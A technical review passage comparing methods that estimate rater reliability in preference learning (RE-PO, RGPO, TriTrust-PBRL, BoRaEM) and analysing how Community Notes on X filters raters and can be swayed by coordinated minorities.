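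The paper's simulations measure error as the angle between the learned and the true preference direction, where 0 is perfect. When labels were flipped at random, the average error was 0.38 for both ordinary DPO and the reweighting method. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, it was 0.59 for ordinary DPO and 0.57 with reweighting, compared with 0.15 for training on the correct labels. Reweighting therefore removed very little of the error that the patterned flips caused.

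### Gains on AlpacaEval 2

Cao and colleagues combined RE-PO with four training methods and two language models. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The table gives win rates after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the method was called LCPO:

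| Training method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

All eight results improved. The published version is somewhat more cautious, claiming that RE-PO "generally" helps, but it reports the same maximum gain of 7.0 points. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, since a win rate near 30% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points before any correction for length.

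The largest gain also depended on the settings. Cao and colleagues varied the initial reliability for DPO on Mistral-7B and reported a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions:

| Initial reliability | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 12.4% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 12.3% |

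On AlpacaEval 2, every setting beat ordinary DPO, but most of the 7-point gain appeared only at 0.9. On Arena-Hard, only 0.9 gave any improvement. Cao and colleagues used 0.9 for the main results and compared the settings on the same benchmarks, so the 7-point gain probably overstates what a developer would get on new data.

In the IPO rows, RE-PO changes the loss as well as the weighting. To get a probability from any training method, it subtracts the loss for the given label from the loss for the reversed label and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. IPO's loss is the squared distance between its score gap, h, and a fixed target, 1/(2β). The difference is therefore (h + 1/(2β))² − (h − 1/(2β))² = 2h/β, because the squared terms cancel. RE-PO then trains with a DPO-style loss instead of IPO's squared one, and that change may account for part of the gain. Cao and colleagues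 acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for such methods.

These experiments also contain no information about differences between raters, because their datasets do not record who labelled what. Cao and colleagues therefore treat all the labels as the work of a single "virtual" rater. The labels came from reward models rather than people. For the Mistral data, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, generated five responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model called PairRM. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For the Llama data, they used a stronger reward model called ArmoRM.

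RE-PO seems to have identified some of PairRM's mistakes. One prompt asked for a document's category as a number and nothing else. The response PairRM preferred gave the right number, then added a long series of invented problems and answered several of them wrongly. The rejected response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that PairRM's label was correct.

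But a method can raise the win rate without identifying the wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared its method with PLC-DPO after flipping 10% to 30% of a dataset's labels at random. Models trained with either method won about 54% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Yet PLC-DPO had corrected flipped and unflipped pairs equally, so its success did not come from telling them apart. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so weaker targets alone do not explain the gains. They may come from training less strongly on pairs that are hard for the model to fit, whether or not their labels are wrong.

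### Tests with more than one rater

The most relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared responses, so RE-PO could estimate each person's reliability separately. With the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 36.3% with ordinary DPO to 40.4% with RE-PO, and Mistral-7B's rose from 30.2% to 32.9%. Cao and colleagues report the same trend with AlpacaEval 2's standard judge.

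Most raters ended up with reliabilities close to 1, and a minority with much lower ones. Cao and colleagues point out that this minority persisted for both language models and for initial reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.99. They cite this and the second judge in response to the concern that the results depend on one particular set-up.

There is good evidence that the method consistently finds some raters who differ from the rest. But Cao and colleagues describe these raters as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", which can fit both a careless rater and a careful one with unusual views. Some of the disagreement in MultiPref is genuine. Changing the initial reliability does not help to separate the two kinds of rater, because the model still learns from the same people. Using a second language model as judge cannot reliably separate them either, because it may have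 the same tastes as the first, as may most raters.

In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO recovers known rater reliabilities. They flipped a controlled share of the labels in copies of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on them. One version had a single simulated rater. In the other, the first of two raters kept the original labels while a growing share of the second rater's labels were flipped. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones in both versions, and the estimate for the first rater stayed stable as the second got worse.

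The experiment shows that the updates work with a real language model that starts out imperfect, a case the theorem does not cover. But the added errors were random, and the original labels provided a steady signal. The experiment did not include raters who make the same mistake on the same kind of pair. The "true" reliabilities were also rates of agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so the test counts any bias GPT-4o shares with the original labels as correct.

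### Estimating reliability before training: RGPO

RGPO, the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimates reliability before fine-tuning begins. It needs labels from several raters on the same pairs, and MultiPref provides four for each of 10,461 pairs. RGPO uses the Dawid–Skene model to estimate how often each rater answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. It then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

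RGPO estimates raters' reliability without using the language model, so a confident wrong prediction by the model cannot lower a correct rater's estimated reliability, and errors cannot build up during training as they can in RE-PO. But if most of the raters share an error, RGPO will still tend to rate those who disagree with them as unreliable.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%. RE-PO gained more, but the two papers trained their models differently. With the weighting by agreement but without the reliability estimation, RGPO's win rate was 35.8%, so most of the gain depended on the estimation. The estimation also turned 29% of pairs into ties, which were dropped, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally.

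RGPO also improved results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters. The researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a separate rater, giving six "raters" who may each be a mixture of people. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The researchers argue that labels in different positions differ systematically, so the positions carry some useful information. But the gain cannot show that RGPO identified which people were reliable.

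The two methods score the raters in MultiPref very differently. RE-PO puts most of them close to 1, while RGPO's average is 0.65. The scales differ because RGPO counts ties as a third possible answer and RE-PO starts everyone at a high value. The methods also treat raters with few labels differently. RGPO gave some of its lowest scores to people who had labelled very few pairs, which the researchers attribute to a lack of data. In RE-PO, a rater whose labels appear in only three batches still gets 73% of their reliability from the initial value, so newcomers keep nearly full influence whether they are careful or careless.

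## Early-majority lock-in in robot reward learning: TriTrust-PBRL

RE-PO starts from a language model that already produces reasonable answers, whereas a robot's reward model usually starts with no information about the task, so the first labels strongly affect which raters it will later match. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, proposes TriTrust-PBRL, a method for preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL), in which a robot learns from comparisons of its behaviour. Misjudging a rater can do more harm with this method because it can not only discount a rater but also treat them as consistently wrong and train on the opposite of their labels.

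### A signed trust value for each rater

The setting is the same as for RIME: raters compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot. If clips A and B have rewards R_A and R_B, the model predicts that rater k prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t_k(R_A − R_B)))

Here t_k is the rater's trust value, which multiplies the reward gap just as each rater's competency does in the model of Shejole and colleagues. If the gap is 1, a rater with a trust of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 prefers it 27% of the time. All raters share one reward model, and training adjusts the rewards and trust values together to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

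A negative value is useful because a rater who always prefers the worse clip knows which clip is better. If one of four raters does this, inverting that rater's labels makes a quarter of the data usable, whereas a filter would discard it. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) had already allowed negative accuracy values for this reason. According to the paper, a program can then adjust one number per rater instead of searching through every way of dividing the raters into honest and adversarial ones. Ten raters can be divided in 1,024 ways.

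Inverting labels makes sense only if there is one correct ranking. Hosseini and colleagues argue that this is usually true in robotics, where the objective is fairly standard, but not for chatbots, where some users want short answers and others want detailed ones.

### What changes a rater's trust

Suppose a rater labels one pair. Let g be the size of the reward gap, and let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−tg)) be the predicted probability that the rater chooses the clip with the higher reward. The loss is −ln p if they choose that clip and −ln(1 − p) if they choose the other. Differentiating with respect to t gives the change in trust at each training step, where η is the step size:

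- If the rater chose the clip with the higher reward, trust rises by ηg(1 − p).
- If the rater chose the other clip, trust falls by ηgp.

In these formulas, the current reward model determines both the size of the gap and which choice counts as a match. The formulas don't account for which clip is actually better, so if the model ranks every pair backwards, a perfect rater never matches it and loses trust with every label.

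The formulas also show where trust ends up if the reward model stops changing. Suppose all gaps have the same size and the rater matches the model on a share A of the pairs. The rises and falls balance when p equals A, which gives

t = ln(A / (1 − A)) / g

With a gap of 1, a rater who matches 90% of the time gets a trust of 2.2, one who matches half the time gets 0, and one who matches 10% of the time gets −2.2. A trust value is therefore an agreement score on a different scale, and it grows without limit for a rater who always matches. To prevent this, Hosseini and colleagues squeeze the values into the range from −1 to 1 and then divide them by the largest absolute value, so at least one rater has a trust of 1 or −1.

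### Two solutions that fit equally well

TriTrust-PBRL predicts labels using only the product of a rater's trust and the reward gap, so it has the same mirror-image solution as the competency model. It fits labels from three reliable raters and one adversary equally well if it reverses the rewards and treats the three as adversaries and the one as reliable.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that once the trust values are scaled in this way, the only ambiguities left are the reversal and the addition of a constant to every reward. The proof requires that raters have some pairs in common. Without that overlap, more ambiguity can remain. If one rater compares only Monday's clips and another only Tuesday's, reversing just the second rater's trust and Tuesday's rewards leaves the fit unchanged. The raters in the experiments labeled separate pairs, but the reward model scored every clip from the same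 features, which limits how far the rewards for one group of clips can be reversed alone.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes the same symmetry for language models. Its method gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1, where 0 means the label is reversed. Reversing every label and changing every w to 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The method penalises each label it reverses, which favours the solution with fewer reversals.

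### The first few updates

TriTrust-PBRL has no such penalty, so the direction depends on how training begins. If all rewards start at zero, the reward gap between any two clips is zero, and the trust values cannot change at first. The rewards do change, because each label raises the chosen clip's reward relative to the other clip's, in proportion to the rater's trust. When all trust values are equal and positive, this amounts to counting votes.

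The table follows one pair of clips, A and B. Three raters always choose A and one always chooses B. All four start with a trust of 0.5, and both step sizes are 0.5. For simplicity, the trust values have no limits. The reward gap is A's reward minus B's. It starts at zero in the left half of the table and happens to start at −1.5 in the right half.

| Update | Gap, zero start | Trust in the three | Trust in the one | Gap, start at −1.5 | Trust in the three | Trust in the one |
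|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.07 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.30 | −1.48 | −0.53 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.11 | −1.82 | −0.76 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.95 | −0.16 | −2.11 | −0.94 | 1.28 |

When training starts from zero, the three raters' labels determine which way the rewards move. Trust in these raters rises, while trust in the fourth falls and is negative after five updates. From then on, every time the fourth rater chooses B, the update raises A's reward.

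In the right half, the first update moves the gap towards the majority's view, from −1.50 to −1.07, but it also lowers trust in the majority to just below zero. Their labels then count in reverse, so the labels from all four raters push the gap further in the direction that only one of them supports.

The numbers are the same whether A or B is the better clip. If B is better, the zero start ends with negative trust in one correct rater, which inverts that rater's labels. As long as the trust stays negative, each further correct label from that rater strengthens the error. By contrast, under the Hao–Duan rule, correct raters in the minority lost weight but could regain it when true outcomes arrived.

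When training starts from zero with equal trust in every rater, and pairs are otherwise similar, the first updates point the right way if more than half of all labels are correct. Having more reliable raters than adversaries does not guarantee this. Suppose six raters are right 65% of the time, four are always wrong, and all ten give the same number of labels. Only 39% of the labels are correct, so training starts in the wrong direction even though the reliable raters outnumber the adversaries.

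### Two hundred runs from each start

Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point on simulated clips with a known true reward. They trained on each mixture of raters 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one:

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one adversary | 100% | 36% |
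| One reliable, three adversaries | 0% | 62.5% |

The zero start made the outcome almost entirely predictable because the majority always won. This is an improvement only when the majority is right. With ten raters and a reliable majority, about 99% of runs from the zero start reached the correct direction, compared with 57% from the large random start.

The large random start did worse than a coin toss. An adversary gives the reverse of a reliable rater's labels, so the second row of the table is the mirror image of the first. A correct result with three adversaries corresponds to a reversed result with three reliable raters. The majority therefore won in about 36% of runs and lost in about 62%. A separate experiment, which varied the size of the random start, shows the same pattern more clearly:

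| Typical starting gap | Three reliable, one adversary | Two reliable, one adversary, one random | Three reliable, one random | One reliable, three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 92% | 100% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 13% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 16% | 28.5% | 0% | 81.5% |

The fourth column is the most surprising. It has no adversaries at all, yet no run found the correct direction from the largest start.

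The size of the first trust updates is a likely explanation. A large random reward makes confident predictions unrelated to the truth, so even a perfect rater contradicts about half of them, and every rater's trust falls towards zero. In the published algorithm, trust starts at 0.01, and dividing by the largest value makes the first change about 100 times bigger. Trust can then overshoot zero and become negative for everyone. With all raters' labels inverted, a reliable majority produces the reversed ranking and an adversarial majority produces the correct one, which roughly matches the table.

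Hosseini and colleagues estimate that a standard network, with its usual random settings, starts with a typical gap of about 0.25 to 0.5. When reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, 92% to 100% of runs with a gap of that size were correct. Larger starting gaps are the danger, and developers can easily avoid them by setting the initial rewards to zero, but this does not help against a wrong majority.

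Developers also have little time to intervene. In runs with three reliable raters and a fourth whose labels were wrong to varying degrees, the fourth rater's trust reached its final level within the first few dozen of 400 updates. A developer who checked the trust values only at the end would see stable, clearly separated scores whether or not the direction was right.

### Learning to control a robot

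In a full robot-learning system, the reward model also affects which data are collected next. The robot learns behaviour that earns a high reward, and raters then compare clips of that behaviour. A mistaken reward can therefore lead the robot away from the behaviour that would expose the mistake.

An earlier version of the paper reports tests on simulated robots, using three reliable raters and one adversary and averaging ten runs for each method. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, TriTrust-PBRL performed nearly as well as a robot trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, failed to learn the task, and RIME fell in between. The results for opening a door were similar. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL beat the other methods but did not match training on the true reward, and its trust values were still changing when training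 ended.

TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was much smaller when the fourth rater answered at random. RIME performed about as well for much of the training on the sweeping task, and all the methods were comparable on the running task. Inverting random labels recovers no information, so a smaller advantage is what one would expect if most of the benefit comes from inverting a rater's labels.

A walking task with five raters tested whether more labels can make up for worse ones. When all or nearly all the raters were reliable, performance was high with 500 to 1,000 comparisons. With two reliable raters and three who answered at random, performance was moderate with that many comparisons and high with 10,000. When adversaries dominated, performance stayed low however many comparisons were used.

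Some mixtures that included adversaries improved sharply at 5,000 comparisons but got worse again at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model misdirected data collection, making later labels less useful. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by using the same clips regardless of what the robot had learned.

### A real crowd without trusted labels

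TriTrust-PBRL's raters were all simulated, whereas Shejole and colleagues fitted their competency model to labels from real people, using a method called BoRaEM. Unlike Crowd-BT, BoRaEM needs no trusted labels to start. It sets every reward to zero and every rater's competency to 0.8, so the first rewards it estimates depend on which items won most of their comparisons.

BoRaEM next estimates each rater's competency. For each comparison, let d be the reward of the item the rater chose minus the reward of the other item. The new competency is

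β = (½ × sum of d) / (sum of κd² + 1)

where κ is about ¼ when the gaps are small. The numerator is positive if the gaps on which the rater matched the rewards add up to more than the gaps on which they did not. As in TriTrust-PBRL, the rater's score therefore depends on the ranking that the labels have produced so far.

The 1 in the denominator pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards zero. If all gaps are 1, a rater who matches the rewards on eight of ten comparisons gets a competency of about 0.86, while one who matches on their only comparison gets 0.4. RE-PO instead leaves newcomers with nearly full influence. BoRaEM's approach limits the harm a careless newcomer can do, but also gives less weight to a careful specialist who has labelled only a few items.

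Shejole and colleagues prove that BoRaEM improves the fit with every round and converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. They also bound how far each round's solution can be from the best one for that round. These results don't guarantee that the ranking is correct, because the reversed ranking has exactly the same likelihood.

The bound also requires conditions far from those of the experiments. Rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect rater would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. For the dataset of photographed faces, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons.

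In practice, the positive starting competency determines the sign. BoRaEM starts by treating every rater as reliable, which works if most labels are right. On the face dataset, plain Bradley–Terry already ordered 79% of pairs correctly, so there was little risk of a reversal. The risk was also low in the tests with added spammers, because even when all of the added raters deliberately gave wrong answers, they made up at most 44% of the total.

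Two results are hard to explain if starting with positive competencies is all that determines the ranking's direction. In one set of simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew competencies evenly from −1 to 1, so about half of the raters were adversarial. A method that starts with every competency positive should then reverse the ranking in about half of the simulations, but BoRaEM's performance stayed high. On the face dataset, they also report identical performance whether all competencies start at a positive value or at its negative. They attribute this to the symmetry of the likelihood, but a reversed ranking has the same likelihood and very different accuracy. The known answers may have helped orient the final rankings, or the scoring may have ignored their direction. The paper describes neither, so these results are weak evidence that BoRaEM can find the right direction on its own.

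### Opposition on every pair and bias on some pairs

Adversaries who reverse every label are convenient for testing but probably rare among paid raters. A more realistic problem is a bias that most raters share on certain items, such as preferring fast movement even when it is unsafe. A single trust value per rater cannot represent this bias, because the value applies to all of the rater's labels.

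Hosseini and colleagues tested three reliable raters alongside a fourth, adversarial rater who was only partly wrong. When they reversed the fourth rater's labels at random half of the time, trust in that rater settled near zero. When they reversed a quarter of the labels, trust dipped briefly below zero and then settled at a mildly positive value. The method therefore measured the rater's average reliability sensibly, but these errors were random and the majority did not share them. They acknowledge that a rater's reliability may vary between situations, and suggest letting trust depend on the content of the clips.

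Suppose three of four raters make the same mistake on 20% of the pairs and are right on the rest. From a zero start, the reward model learns the majority's view on every kind of pair, so the three biased raters match it all the time and the correct rater matches it 80% of the time. If all gaps are 1, the earlier formula gives the correct rater a trust of about 1.4, which is lower than the others' but still positive. The method therefore does not invert the correct rater's labels, and the damage is smaller than in a full reversal. But the trust values don't reveal the mistake, because all four are positive and the correct rater looks slightly careless.

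Changing every sign would not correct the learned ranking, which is wrong on 20% of the pairs, because the reversed ranking would be wrong on the other 80%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives a geometric version of this problem. Each preference is a direction in a space of features, and the label for a pair depends on which response lies further in that direction. If the features are spread evenly, two directions 36 degrees apart disagree on 20% of pairs. If the labels are wrong on exactly those pairs, the data are what a perfectly consistent person with the second preference would produce. Ordinary DPO moves towards that preference, and the reweighting method stays near it because it starts from the DPO result.

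The two problems also require different amounts of outside information. To choose between a ranking and its mirror image, developers only need to know which one is correct. If the correct version orders 90% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over five randomly chosen trusted labels picks it about 99% of the time. When the bias affects 20% of pairs, five random trusted labels include only one affected pair on average. A single disagreement could easily be an ordinary mistake, so developers would need many more trusted labels, preferably on the kinds of pairs where they suspect a bias.

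## Community Notes: raters filtered by agreement with the published result

In Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and a statistical model fitted to these ratings determines which notes appear under the posts. X then compares each person's ratings with those results and drops the ratings of people who match too rarely. The statistical model plays the role of the reward model here.

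*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people up to December 2025. The same ratings now also determine what happens to AI-written notes. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

### How the model scores a note

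An early version of Birdwatch published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A note could reach that level by appealing strongly to one political side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the vote count with a model that tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to people with a particular viewpoint. It uses matrix factorisation, a method that film recommendation services made popular. If "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

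predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n. It is positive when the two have the same sign, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes from the rater's own side. The model estimates each viewpoint, a single number, from the pattern of ratings alone.

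Fitting the model sets all these numbers to keep the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can. Suppose μ is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and everyone who rates a note marks it helpful. If half of them have a viewpoint of 0.5 and half −0.5, viewpoint cannot explain the support, and the note's estimated helpfulness is 0.72. If all of them have a viewpoint of 0.5, the model attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint, and the note's estimated helpfulness is only 0.35.

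X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. The 2022 version labelled notes at −0.08 or below "not helpful" and those in between "needs more ratings". In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 7.9% of notes as helpful, 4.0% as not helpful and 88.1% as needing more ratings in data up to January 2025.

Like TriTrust-PBRL, this model has a mirror image, since reversing the sign of every viewpoint leaves the predictions unchanged. This is harmless here because a note's helpfulness is a separate term that does not change sign. The model also cannot classify a rater as an adversary and invert their ratings, and X can only remove them.

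### The rater filter

Wojcik and colleagues describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Leave out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.
2. Fit the model to the remaining ratings and give each note a provisional label.
3. Calculate each rater's helpfulness score, the share of their early ratings that match the provisional labels. Notes labelled "needs more ratings" do not count.
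4. Remove all ratings from anyone who scores below 66%. People who write notes must also have a good record as writers.
5. Fit the model again without the people removed, and publish notes according to the new labels.

The helpfulness score measures agreement, and each rater's weight is either 1 or 0. In the 2022 data, the filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, even though this step was meant to exclude only very poor raters.

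A single cut-off also makes mistakes when raters have few early ratings. The table compares a good rater, who matches the labels 80% of the time in the long run, with one who matches half the time:

| Early ratings that count | Chance of removing the good rater | Chance of keeping the other rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 26% | 19% |
| 30 | 3% | 5% |

The first fit includes the ratings under test, so the provisional labels are not held-out predictions either. If a note has five ratings, each rater supplies a fifth of the evidence for the label they are judged against.

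Later versions of the rules keep the same structure. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page in the Community Notes guide, gives the same 66% cut-off and adds a penalty for marking abusive notes as helpful. The score is now (s − 10h) / t, where t is the number of early ratings that count, s is the number that match, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes the rater marked as helpful. Someone with 38 matches out of 40 scores 0.95. Marking one such note as helpful lowers the score to 0.70, and marking two lowers it to 0.45, below the cut-off. The code X published in June 2025 still required about two thirds of ratings to match. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, confirm that the system still represents each viewpoint as a single number and uses a 0.40 threshold. They also list newer components, including one that detects groups of accounts that rate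 together and one that delays publication to gather more ratings.

A separate score, Rating Impact, affects what contributors can do. It rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when the rating does not. Newcomers can rate notes but cannot write their own until their Rating Impact reaches 5 (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*).

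### What the safeguards protect against

If all ratings counted towards the helpfulness score, raters could wait for a note's status and then agree with it. The 2022 rules therefore counted only a note's first five ratings, and only those made within 48 hours of its creation. X publishes rating data after 48 hours, so these raters could not look up how others had voted. Under the current guide, ratings count if they are made within 48 hours and before the note first receives a status.

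This prevents raters from copying the published result, but they can still forecast it. X publishes its code and past ratings, and a rater who has seen many notes succeed or fail can often guess whether the next one will succeed. Raters therefore have the same incentive to predict the model as they do under the Hao–Duan rule without outside outcomes.

The timing rule also applies only to scoring raters. Late ratings still affect a note's status, so they can change the standard by which X judges the early raters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 published notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Publication brought a surge of new ratings. Raters with views similar to the writer's tended to add support, while those with opposing views tended to add negative ratings, and a counterfactual analysis suggests that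 the negative ratings contributed substantially to notes disappearing. When a note returns to "needs more ratings", early raters who called it helpful lose credit for a match. If it then becomes "not helpful", their ratings count as errors.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a published note as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status after about 24 hours. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the reporters found that this channel and another had made at least twenty other appeals about notes.

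The requirement for support across viewpoints protects against errors shared by only one side. The model can attribute that side's ratings to viewpoint, so the affected notes usually stay at "needs more ratings" and don't lower the score of anyone who disagreed about them. But if both sides share an error, the model treats it like real agreement when estimating the note's helpfulness, and the few raters who noticed the mistake get lower scores. The scores are also weak evidence of how people rate contested notes, because those notes rarely get a label.

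Wojcik and colleagues found evidence that the system as a whole selects useful notes. They showed misleading posts, with or without a note, to random samples of Twitter users outside the programme. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%. In a later survey of 15,935 people, it was about 26% for notes the new algorithm scored highly. Because these surveys tested only the notes, they don't show whether the filter removed the right raters.

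### When 12% of raters are enough

Testing the filter itself requires knowing which notes are truly helpful, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated ratings and ran X's published code on them. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint and every rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated ratings from the formula the algorithm assumes, with some noise. They copied the distributions of ratings per rater and per note from X's data, and tuned the simulation to give about the same share of "helpful" ratings.

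This is a favourable test, since the algorithm's assumptions hold exactly. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistically sparse ratings, both error rates rose to roughly 30–40%, even though the raters were still honest and neither raters nor notes were polarised.

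The researchers then added bad raters who, without coordinating, judged unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When bad raters were rare, the filter missed some of them, but they did little damage. As they became more common, the filter caught most of them. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, the filter stopped working, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. If the bad raters reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, this happened when they made up more than 20% of raters.

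Truong and colleagues explain that at this point the bad raters shift the consensus enough that they no longer disagree with it. The rules for scoring raters make this easier. In the data up to January 2025, about two thirds of the notes with a verdict were helpful. A bad rater who rated a similar mix of notes would match the verdict on only about a third of them, and the filter would remove that rater. But bad raters only need to push the helpful notes back to "needs more ratings", not all the way to "not helpful", because notes without a verdict don't count towards anyone's score. The bad raters are then scored only on unhelpful notes, which they rate honestly and so match the verdicts.

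In the robot experiments, a wrong direction usually required a wrong majority, whereas here about one bad rater in eight is enough. A likely reason is that Community Notes requires support across viewpoints. Truong and colleagues' honest raters were not polarised, so the split between honest and bad raters could become the largest regular disagreement in the data, which the model would then treat as a difference in viewpoint.

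Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 88% of a note's raters mark it helpful and 12% mark it not helpful. If both groups have the same mixture of viewpoints, the note's helpfulness is 0.62, and X publishes it. If the model instead places the 88% at 0.5 and the 12% at −0.5, helpfulness is 0.32, and X does not publish it. All the support then comes from one side, so the small group on the other side can block the note.

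Coordinated raters can also target notes with one viewpoint. When the simulated bad raters tried to suppress only helpful notes with that viewpoint, the algorithm published none of them once bad raters made up about 20% of all raters, while other notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% bad raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Selvam and colleagues separately found that coordinated groups could push some poor notes above the threshold, and report that X has deployed countermeasures.

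The 12% figure comes from one simulated dataset for each combination of settings, with raters who reverse their judgement on every helpful note, so the exact figure should not be assumed to hold for the real service. Real raters probably oppose notes less consistently, but they are also polarised, and polarisation made the algorithm easier to disrupt in the simulations.

Real data also show that a few raters can change thousands of verdicts. Nudo and colleagues ran X's code on the full set of ratings, then again without the most active raters. When the ten most active were removed, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes labelled "helpful" lost that label, and 7,768 of the 111,429 labelled "not helpful" lost theirs. The most active raters were also more politically one-sided than the rest. The experiment doesn't show which set of verdicts was better. But every changed verdict also changes the scores of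 the people who rated that note early, so a few very active raters help set the standard for everyone else.

### The 2022 rule and the minority's ratings

Real raters may try to protect their scores, unlike simulated ones. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in *Auditing the Auditors*, studying the period after September 2022, when Twitter introduced Rating Impact and tied privileges to agreement with the published result. They used the programme's matrix factorisation code to estimate each rater's viewpoint each week, and took 1 October 2022 as the dividing date. They call raters "minority-aligned" if their viewpoint falls on the less common side.

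| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who were minority-aligned | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority-aligned raters from neutral | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between alignment and rating, 1,202 continuing users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Controversial posts whose first note became helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Other posts whose first note became helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

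Alignment here means f_u × f_n, the rater's viewpoint times the note's. A correlation of 0.792 means that the 1,202 users' ratings depended heavily on whether a note shared their viewpoint, and that dependence was much weaker after the rule. Minority-aligned raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Those are the notes on which a rater with an uncommon view is most likely to disagree with the published result.

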